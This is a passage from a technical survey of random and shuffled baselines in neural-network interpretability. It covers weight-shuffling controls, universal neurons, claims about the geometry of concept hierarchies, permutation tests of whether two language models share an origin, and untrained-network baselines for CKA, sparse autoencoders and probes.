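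A later paper by Schnaus, Phillip Isola (who co-proposed the original hypothesis) and others bears on global geometry. As Shi and colleagues describe it, they matched images to captions without any paired examples, using only the geometry that a vision model and a language model share. On average, the correct partner ranked behind 15% of the candidates, compared with 50% for random guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, a model trained on paired images and captions. Input-corrected CKA predicted matching success better than neighbour overlap did. The shared geometry is therefore real and useful, if coarse, but the experiment doesn't test whether it grows with capability.

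## Controls that shuffle or rotate trained weights

Researchers can build a chance baseline for trained weights by shuffling or rotating them. Each method preserves some properties of the original weight matrix and destroys others, and a test can detect only the properties that were destroyed. The same score can therefore have a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸ under one control and about 0.7 under another.

### What each control keeps

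In the table, each row of the weight matrix holds one unit's input weights, so each row is a direction in the residual stream.

| Control | Keeps | Destroys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh Gaussian entries with the same standard deviation | shape and overall size | singular values, differences in row length, extreme entries, all directions |
| Shuffled entries | the exact set of entries, including extreme ones | singular values, differences in row length, all directions |
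| Shuffled rows | every row, the singular values, the subspace the matrix reads from | which unit has which row |
| Random rotation of the residual stream | singular values, row lengths, angles between rows | alignment with other matrices and with the coordinate axes |
| Random subspaces matched to the data's covariance | the number of dimensions, the preference for high-variance directions | the particular directions chosen |
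| Shuffled token labels | every token vector, the size and overlap of word categories | which token has which vector |

Replacing the trained weights with random Gaussian values usually gives similar results to shuffling them, because both produce singular values close to the Marchenko–Pastur band. The results can differ when a few weights are far larger than the rest.

Many scores, including the composition score and the projection kernel, do not depend on the order of a reading matrix's rows, so shuffling the rows leaves them unchanged. This control is useful only when the order matters, for example when comparing unit 17 of one model with unit 17 of another.

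The covariance-matched control comes from neuroscience, where Elsayed and colleagues used it in 2016 to compare activity in monkeys' motor cortex before and during movement. It draws random vectors with the same covariance as the recorded activity and makes them perpendicular. The subspace they span tends to lie along the directions in which the activity varies most.

### One score under five controls

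Suppose an attention head reads from a 768-dimensional residual stream through a 64 × 768 matrix W, and an earlier component writes along a unit vector u. A natural score is ‖Wu‖² / ‖W‖_F², the share of W's squared Frobenius norm that lies along u. Suppose this share is 0.5%, compared with an average of 1/768, or 0.13%, over all directions.

Suppose also that one singular value accounts for half of W's squared Frobenius norm, and the other 63 share the rest equally. The direction corresponding to that singular value holds 5% of the activation variance, and the remaining variance is spread evenly over the other directions.

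| Control | Average share | p-value of the observed 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh Gaussian entries | 0.13% | below 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Shuffled entries | 0.13% | similarly small |
| Random rotation of W | 0.13% | 0.01 |
| Shuffled rows of W | 0.5% every time | 1 |
| Random u with the covariance of the activations | about 2% | about 0.7 |

Gaussian entries spread the matrix's size over 64 directions, so the share varies little between draws, and the observed 0.5% is 16 standard deviations above the average. Rotation keeps the dominant singular value, so the share varies much more, as the composition score does. When u is drawn with the covariance of the activations, it often has a large component along the dominant direction, and the observed share is lower than most of the shares from these draws.

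Each of these p-values is valid, but for a different null hypothesis. The Gaussian result could be due entirely to W's uneven singular values. The rotation result shows that W and u are better aligned than two random orientations usually are. Only the covariance-matched control tests whether the head reads this component more strongly than it reads typical activity in the stream, and here the head does not.

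### Universal neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models trained from different random seeds develop the same neurons, the individual units in a transformer's feed-forward layers. The researchers recorded neuron activations on 100 million tokens in five versions of GPT-2 medium, each with 98,304 neurons. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models and averaged the four results.

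Shuffling the tokens would set the baseline far too low. If tokens were independent, the best match among 98,304 unrelated neurons would have a correlation of about 0.0005. Two neurons that both respond slightly more to capital letters would easily exceed that.

The team used a rotated basis instead. They replaced the neurons of each layer with random mixtures, each of which adds up all the layer's activations with Gaussian weights. This is approximately a random rotation. The mixtures respond to the same inputs and contain nearly the same information as the original layer, but they no longer correspond to individual neurons. The excess correlation of a neuron is

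excess = average best correlation with real neurons − average best correlation with mixtures

For example, a neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 has an excess correlation of 0.6. Both averages come from searching a whole model, so subtracting one from the other also removes much of the inflation that searching causes.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues call the neurons above 0.5 universal, but acknowledge there is "no principled threshold". Most of the universal neurons they examined had a clear interpretation, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma.

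The rotation keeps the layer's information and destroys only its division into neurons, so a high excess correlation is evidence that a single neuron has the same role in both models. Models with a low excess correlation could still have learned the same feature, because they could represent it along a mixture of many neurons, which a comparison of single neurons would miss.

Subtracting the baseline can also penalise frequently active neurons more than rarely active ones. The baseline uses sums of thousands of activations, which tend to be roughly normally distributed unless a few neurons dominate. A neuron that is always either fully on or off can have a correlation of at most 0.27 with a normally distributed quantity if it is on for 1% of tokens, and at most 0.80 if it is on for half. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are active less often than others and have more skewed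 activations. The baseline may account for part of this, and repeating the comparison with the raw correlations would show how much.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens and three cut-offs. The table gives the share of neurons that counted as universal:

| Cut-off for excess correlation | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
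| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The share of universal neurons grows during training at every cut-off, not just the chosen 0.5, and it roughly doubles each time the cut-off falls by 0.1. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints.

Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter by setting those neurons' outputs to zero. This changed the models' predictions substantially, whereas zeroing the non-universal neurons changed them very little. The second result is surprising if it covers all the non-universal neurons, which make up about 95% of the total. Gurnee and colleagues also found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so removing them should do more damage even if universality is irrelevant. The comparison therefore needs a control that removes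 the same number of non-universal neurons, with weights of similar size, from the same layers.

### The claim that concept hierarchies are orthogonal

A language model has an output vector, called an unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of this vector with the model's final activation determines how likely the token is to come next. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) used unembeddings to study hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog.

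They argue that a vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. If so, it should be orthogonal to whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They took 593 noun concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. After whitening the unembeddings, they estimated a vector for each concept from the words that belong to it. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero throughout the hierarchy.

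*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, applied the original code to a set of emotions, including the opposites joy and sadness, and to five nonsense categories of about 100 random words each. Both sets produced plots much like those for animals. The critique also obtained the same geometry from random, untrained unembeddings.

According to the critique, this happens because whitening pushes token vectors toward being perpendicular. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would pass the test. Gemma has far too few dimensions for that, but two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.02.

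In a reply, Park objected that the emotion plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. Using the critique's word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, ten times the typical value for random directions. Opposites need not have a negative cosine under this theory, because the vectors for joy and sadness both contain the vector for their shared parent, emotion. He agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the revised paper added several.

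### Why nested word lists are enough

One of the new baselines replaced the true parent with a random concept, which moved the cosines far from zero. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that everything in high dimensions is orthogonal. The parent appears in both vectors being compared, once with a minus sign. If the parent and child are unrelated and equally long, the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71, so a value of zero needs an explanation.

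The other baseline shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "diamond". The categories kept their words, but the vectors were no longer related to the words' meanings. The cosines were still close to zero.

The reason is that the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Suppose that the parent has N words, the child has n of them, and the word vectors are perpendicular with length L. Let each concept vector be the average of its words. Each shared word contributes L²/(Nn) to the dot product of parent and child, and there are n shared words, so

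parent · child = L²/N

The parent's dot product with itself is also L²/N, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly zero, whatever the words mean. This fails for the sums of word vectors in the critique's worked example, but it holds for averages, which also match the definition Park and colleagues use.

Nested lists also make parent and child vectors similar. In the same calculation, their cosine is √(n/N), so a child with half of its parent's words has a cosine of 0.71 with it, even when all the vectors are random. Park and colleagues saw this in their shuffled data, where parents and children remained similar but siblings became nearly orthogonal.

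To remove the effect of nesting, the team estimated each concept from a random 70% of its words, chosen separately for each concept, so the parent's sample no longer contains all of the child's. The dot product of parent and child is still L²/N on average, but the parent's squared length rises to L²/(0.7N) because it averages fewer words. Subtracting the squared length from the dot product therefore now gives a negative number. For random vectors, the cosine should be about −0.24 if the child has half of its parent's words and −0.10 if it has a tenth.

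The shuffled vectors had cosines around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed close to zero. This answers the critique's main objection, because the shuffled vectors are exactly as white as the real ones, so neither whitening nor nesting can explain the difference.

### What survives of the hierarchy claim

The best-supported result is that concepts have linear representations. When Park and colleagues estimated a concept's vector from 70% of its words, the other 30% scored close to 1 along that vector, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings, the held-out words also scored close to 0. The similarity between siblings is also real, since shuffling removes it.

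The orthogonality is harder to interpret, because averaging produces some of it even when the categories are real. Suppose a parent has two equally large children with average vectors c₁ and c₂. The parent's average is (c₁ + c₂)/2, so

parent · (c₁ − parent) = (‖c₁‖² − ‖c₂‖²) / 4

This is zero whenever the two children's vectors have the same length, whatever the angle between them. An invented category of "birds and chemicals" would therefore pass if the average bird vector and the average chemical vector were equally long. For a parent with more children, the dot products, weighted by the size of each child, always average to zero, though those for individual children can be nonzero. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were not close to zero.

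Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimator than averaging, but they describe the two as similar. Shuffling the tokens destroys both the clusters of related words and the hierarchy. A more specific control would group unrelated real categories under invented parents, which would destroy only the hierarchy.

The paper's intervention experiment also needs the split-data control. Adding a vector of length 1 that points from "scientist" to "contestant" raised the log-odds of contestant words over scientist words by 14.4 on average. It changed the log-odds between athlete and player words, both types of contestant, by only −0.15, with a standard deviation of 1.1. In two other examples, the log-odds changed by 5.1 and 9.8 for the target concept and by less than 0.4 for the other concept.

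Random vectors would produce much the same result, because the experiment tested each direction on the same words that defined it. After whitening, the squared length of a token vector averages 2,048. For two categories of 50 random words, the smallest size the team allowed, the expected change between the categories is √(2,048 × 2/50), or about 9. Between two words in the same category, the change averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Larger categories would give smaller changes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for selective control until someone repeats it with held-out words.

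Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a different explanation for the orthogonality that remains. They found that the tendency of two words to appear near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet. They built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone. With the same 70% samples, these vectors also gave cosines close to zero for true parents and far from zero for random ones.

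Nava and Wyart therefore accept that the geometry is real but doubt that it reflects a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. The model may still use the geometry, but finding it is not evidence that the model does, because simple word statistics would produce it anyway.

The main test compares the leading directions of real word vectors with those the theory predicts for small trees of 15 words. Shuffling the word labels across the whole vocabulary tests whether the vectors in a tree belong to the right words. Shuffling them only within a tree keeps its 15 vectors and all their similarities, so it tests whether each word is in the right position. Vectors from both Gemma and a simple word-embedding method matched the theory much better than vocabulary-wide shuffles did.

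The claim may also be limited to single words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method can't handle names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth". In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) applied the estimator to mathematical concepts, using activations on texts about each concept instead of unembeddings. The cosines were −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. Both are close to the −0.71 expected for unrelated vectors of equal length, so this hierarchy shows almost no sign of the predicted orthogonality.

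### Testing whether two models share an origin

A shuffle gives the most reliable p-values when a symmetry of the network guarantees that the shuffled weights were as likely as the real ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses such a symmetry to test whether two models started from independent random weights. If one developer fine-tuned another's model, the starting weights were not independent.

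The symmetry is that reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. The argument for exact p-values then has three steps:

1. Before training, the random weights of every unit come from the same distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely.
2. Standard training algorithms treat all units alike. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same final network in that different order.
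3. Every order of the trained units is therefore equally likely too, even after trillions of tokens.

If two models are independent, the actual order of the first model's units should match the second model no better than a random order does, but fine-tuning leaves most units in their original positions. Randomly reordering the trained model's units gives a valid null distribution without retraining, which the permutation test uses to compute a p-value.

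This holds whatever data the two models were trained on, and only one of them has to satisfy the assumptions. The argument would fail if, for example, the learning rate depended on a unit's position. Zhu and colleagues extend the argument to dropout, which switches off random units during training.

A test based on 99 reorderings can't give a p-value below 0.01. To get smaller p-values, the team pairs the units of the two models one to one by cosine similarity and checks whether paired units tend to have the same position. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random permutation. The probability that every unit is paired with the one in the same position is 1/120 with five units and almost zero with thousands. The team uses a rank correlation to measure how closely the positions agree, converts it to a p-value with a standard formula, and combines the results from all layers. The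 layers count as independent tests because each has its own arbitrary order.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 pairs with a shared origin. Some results for Llama 2 7B, using the weights of the feed-forward layers:

| Compared with | Shared origin? | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B (the previous generation) | no | 0.60 |
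| Amber | no | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | no | 0.36 |
| Code Llama 7B | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The method traced Llemma to Llama 2 even though Llemma had trained on another 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B.

Comparing the models' predictions would have been less reliable. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differ more from Llama 2's than do those of LLaMA and Amber, which don't descend from Llama 2. Earlier work had also found that the plain distance between two models' weights is sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. When Zhu and colleagues compared this distance with the distances after reordering the weights, they could correctly separate all the related pairs from the unrelated ones.

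To check for false positives, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data, changing only the initial weights and the data order. Across four checkpoints and four tests, the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027. If the tests were independent, a minimum this low would occur by chance about one time in three. Similar training alone therefore did not trigger a positive result, at least up to 18 billion tokens.

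Shuffling a model's hidden units can hide its origin from the exact test. To address this, Zhu and colleagues use the fact that in many modern feed-forward layers, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers computed from separate sets of weights. They match the units of the two models using each set of weights separately, then test whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling the units moves both sets of weights together, so it doesn't affect the agreement.

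This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its p-values for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. It also works for models of different sizes. Comparing every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with every layer of Llama 3.2 3B showed which layers Meta had reused in the smaller model. The cut-off was 0.0001, so fewer than one false match would be expected across the 896 comparisons.

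A low p-value here means only that two models are not independent. One may derive from the other, or both may derive from a third. A model trained from fresh random weights to imitate another's outputs counts as independent, so the test can't detect that kind of copying.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. As evidence, the group computed the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer of both models and compared how it changed from the first layer to the last. These two profiles, which served as weight fingerprints, had a correlation of 0.927.

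Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licence terms of the open-source code it used. In reply, Pangu developers also applied the same fingerprint to Baichuan2-13B, a model from a third company, as a baseline. They reported correlations of 0.84 with Pangu and 0.86 with Qwen2.5-14B.

If those figures are right, a correlation of 0.927 is weak evidence of copying. The spread of the weights may rise or fall with depth in similar ways in many transformers, and any two profiles with the same trend will have a high correlation. A valid baseline would compare many pairs of models known to have separate origins. Shuffling the layers would not provide one, because layers, unlike hidden units, are not interchangeable. Pangu and Qwen scored higher than the pairs in Huawei's reply, but those pairs are too few to show how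 often unrelated models would reach 0.927.

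## What untrained networks and random dictionaries score

An untrained network is usually a stricter null model than shuffled data, because it still processes the real inputs in the right order. Two image classifiers with random weights can have a CKA of 0.99 on the same pictures. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models with random weights score about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. A score can therefore be far above a shuffled baseline even when training contributed nothing to it.

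### Random layers keep similar inputs similar

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of independent random weights. If two inputs have a cosine of c, the values they produce at any one output unit have a correlation of c over the random choice of weights. With m output units, the cosine of the two outputs is in effect an estimate of c from m samples, and its standard deviation is about (1 − c²)/√m. For c = 0.5 and 768 units, that is 0.027.

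A second random network would give nearly the same cosine, even though the two share no weights. Linear CKA compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. Both random networks keep the arrangement close to that of the raw inputs, so their CKA is close to 1.

Adding a ReLU changes the cosines, but in the same way for every random network. In a wide layer, the new cosine is close to

c′ = (√(1 − c²) + c · (π − arccos c)) / π

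For c = 0 this gives 1/π, the offset that ReLU creates between unrelated vectors. Repeating the formula shows what happens with depth:

| Cosine of two inputs | After one random ReLU layer | After four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

An untrained network shrinks the differences between inputs, but the most similar inputs remain the most similar. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries each token's original vector past every layer, which preserves more of their relative similarities.

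A permutation test on two untrained networks would probably give the lowest possible p-value. That result would be correct because the two sets of activations are related, but the relation comes from the inputs.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues measured this effect in ResNet-18, an image classifier, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They made two random networks by adding independent noise to every parameter of a trained one. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, much larger than most of the trained weights. At the first layer, the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 pictures. The trained network and a copy fine-tuned on similar pictures scored only 0.95, although they should have much more in common.

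The proposed correction uses a table K₀ of similarities between the raw pictures. For each network's similarity table K, it finds the number α that makes K − αK₀ as small as possible and replaces K with this difference. It then removes any negative eigenvalues, so that the result is a valid table of dot products, and computes CKA as usual.

After the correction, the trained pair scored higher than the random pair, as expected (0.72 versus 0.43). The random pair's score may be largely a small-sample effect. With 20 inputs, an effective dimension of 8 is enough to give unrelated activations an average CKA of 8/19, or 0.42.

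In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues compared one classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with 50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. They counted how many of the 50 pairs scored above the 95% range for pairs of random networks. They built the random networks either by adding heavy noise to the ImageNet classifier's weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer.

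| Block of layers | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

In the third block, ordinary CKA detects every trained pair or none, depending on how the researcher randomised the weights. The correction removes this disagreement in the early blocks. In the last three of the eight blocks, neither ordinary nor corrected CKA detects more than 2% of the pairs. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers may really differ, because the two data sets contain different kinds of objects. The correction also assumes that input similarity adds linearly to a network's table, which is less plausible after many layers. Subtracting the previous layer's table instead improved detection in deep blocks,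 but it discards what the earlier layers learned.

The correction can also reverse a conclusion. The team fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian texts. They expected the model to change most when the texts differed most from English. The rank correlation between the similarity of the languages and the similarity of the models before and after fine-tuning was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. The exact values are uncertain with only four languages, but such a large change is hard to dismiss.

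### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

If random layers preserve the structure of their inputs, an SAE may find that structure and produce features that look learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

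| Version | Layer weights | Token embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | the model's actual starting weights | the model's actual starting embeddings |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Gaussian, likewise |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | Gaussian, likewise | trained |
| Noise control | trained | fresh noise for every token, even a repeated one |

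The noise control breaks the link between a word and its vector, so its features should be impossible to explain.

The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, a language model read the texts that activated it most strongly and wrote an explanation. The model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activate the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

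All three random versions had scores similar to the trained model's, and only the noise control scored clearly lower. In Pythia-6.9B, the four example features from layers 0 and 4 of the trained model scored between 0.84 and 0.99, while those from the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well.

Features from random models mostly respond to single words. One feature from layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B had the word "trainers" in all three of its top examples, which were about tennis coaches, medical practice equipment and running shoes. The generated explanation mentioned people who train others, which made the feature sound like a concept even though it responded to the spelling regardless of meaning.

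Sparse features can survive random weights. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the sparse coefficients z, so an SAE can still recover them. In simulations by Heap and colleagues, a small random network also made Gaussian inputs easier to write as sparse sums. Some apparent sparsity can therefore come from the architecture as well as the inputs, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more.

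Token entropy did separate trained from random models. It measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, and is zero for a feature that responds to only one token. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, stayed low in random ones and was high at every depth in the noise control. The two example features from layer 0 of the trained Pythia-6.9B had entropies of 0.01 and 0.05, while those from layer 28 had 0.42 and 0.48.

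Only the trained models had features that were both spread over many tokens and easy to explain. For example, a feature in layer 16 responded to numbers such as house numbers in European street addresses. It had an entropy of 0.41 and an interpretability score of 0.96. But the two examples from layer 28 had interpretability scores of only 0.63 and 0.71. Averaging such scores rewards simple features, so a random model full of word detectors can match a trained model with more abstract features.

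The interpretability score is also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. In the main experiment, the SAEs had dictionaries 64 times as wide as the residual stream and 32 active features per token. For Pythia-1B, the team also trained SAEs with dictionaries twice as wide as the residual stream and four active features per token. The smaller SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction, but the interpretability scores barely changed.

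In the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reported that several interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic researchers found that an SAE trained on a small transformer was much less interpretable when they randomised the transformer's weights. The result therefore probably depends on how one measures interpretability.

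One informal report gives an average MCS between dictionary directions of above 0.95 for two dictionaries trained on the same model, and below roughly 0.3 for a trained model compared with a randomised one. Two independently trained models could also score near chance, since they need not use the same directions, so a low score alone would not distinguish a randomised model from a trained one.

Heap and colleagues limit their claim to average scores and don't argue that SAEs miss what a model has learned. The entropy results suggest that SAEs capture some of it.

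### Sparse autoencoders with random directions

A complementary experiment keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to find out whether standard benchmarks can tell a learned dictionary from a random one. They trained three restricted kinds of SAE:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change. Only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, can learn.
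- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions, but training can turn each one as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
- The frozen encoder has random directions for detecting features. Training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The team compared them with fully trained SAEs on four measures. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces. The interpretability score is how accurately a language model predicts which texts activate a feature, given the feature's description. Sparse probing selects the one or five features that best distinguish, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately they classify new texts. Causal editing alters feature activations to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes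 and how often other facts stay the same.

The table gives results for one kind of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, with 73,728 features of which about 160 are active at a time:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
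| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Interpretability was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

No single random baseline matches full training on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines do match it, but they take the best baseline separately for each measure. The soft-frozen decoder does well on interpretability and editing but loses 13 percentage points on five-feature probing. The frozen decoder comes close on one-feature probing but does badly on editing.

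The gaps also look smaller than they are because the probing and editing scales don't start at zero. Guessing gives 0.5 in probing, and an edit that changes nothing would score up to 0.5 because it leaves all the other facts intact. For example, one frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. If editing scores are measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder in the table keeps only about a quarter of the fully trained SAE's advantage, and the frozen encoder keeps almost two thirds.

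### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training, but it can learn a lot. For any given target direction, the best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions starts at a cosine of about 0.09, or 85 degrees. The limit of 0.8 on cosine with the starting direction lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, which can raise its cosine with the target to 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of being able to represent a given direction exactly. But a cosine of 0.67 is just below the 0.7 cut-off that Paulo and Belrose used to count features as the same when comparing SAEs.

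This objection explains only part of the result. With a limit of 0.95, the cosine with a target can reach only about 0.4. Explained variance fell to 69% under that limit, but the scores for one-feature probing (0.64) and editing (0.68) barely changed. Small turns can evidently improve an SAE a great deal, since fixed isotropic directions explain just 43% of the variance. The frozen decoder in the table does better, at 57%, because the team drew its directions with the same covariance as the activations.

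Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds in three layers of two language models, for two kinds of SAE. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at one-feature probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. The other comparisons are weak evidence of equality, because three seeds can easily miss a real difference. The benchmarks are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard test suite from which the team took its probing and editing tests. Two other tests in the suite proved unreliable, and the rest varied more between repeated runs and distinguished SAEs less well than researchers had assumed.

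Artificial data provide more direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that generated them. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these three, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the other three kinds found 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

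The paper presents these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and does not reject SAEs. That seems right, because another test does separate learned from random directions. Two SAEs with independently frozen decoders would have an average best match of about 0.09 with each other. The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained from different seeds matched far more closely, so they had learned something about the activations. This doesn't show that the transformer had learned it, since SAEs trained on a random transformer might also match each other by finding the same word detectors.

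### Testing probes against random networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, popularised testing interpretability methods on randomised networks. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a classifier's decision, but some still looked plausible after the team randomised the classifier's weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to language models and begins with a deliberately careless analysis. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT language model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. They correlated every principal component in every layer with whether the review was positive. Because they ran many tests at a cut-off of p < 0.05, they found some significant correlations, but they don't expect these to survive a correction for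 multiple comparisons.

A linear probe trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this effect. The averaged activations of a random network still depend on which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" predict a bad review.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network. The p-value comes from the same formula as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffles. The paper tries this on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

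| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all trained layers are better | no layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | large effects | only the middle layers are better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | about 100 standard deviations better at the embeddings | about 25 standard deviations better by the final layers |

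For the place names, the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore add information about geography, but much of what they would seem to add in a comparison with guessing was already in the embeddings.

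BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, though it never became significant, and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences.

### Choosing the untrained network

Networks described as "untrained" can differ in ways that affect the baseline, and one important difference is the scale of their weights. Suppose each of 12 layers adds a random vector to the residual stream, and each added vector is s times as long as the token's original vector. All these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the final activation and the original token vector is about 1/√(1 + 12s²). This is 0.28 for s = 1 and 0.94 for s = 0.1, where the network does little more than copy its embeddings.

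Heap and colleagues found that the re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, especially in how strongly the SAE features were active in larger models. They suggest this is because re-randomising preserves the scale of the trained weights. Since training produces that scale, the step-0 model is the better baseline for measuring what training changed overall. The re-randomised model is better for testing whether the particular weights matter once their scale is fixed.

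Normalisation layers complicate the choice of baseline. Many image classifiers rescale activations using averages stored during training. If a researcher randomises the weights but keeps the old averages, activations throughout the network can have the wrong scale, and the baseline is then no longer that of a working untrained network. The researcher should therefore recompute the averages after randomising the weights.

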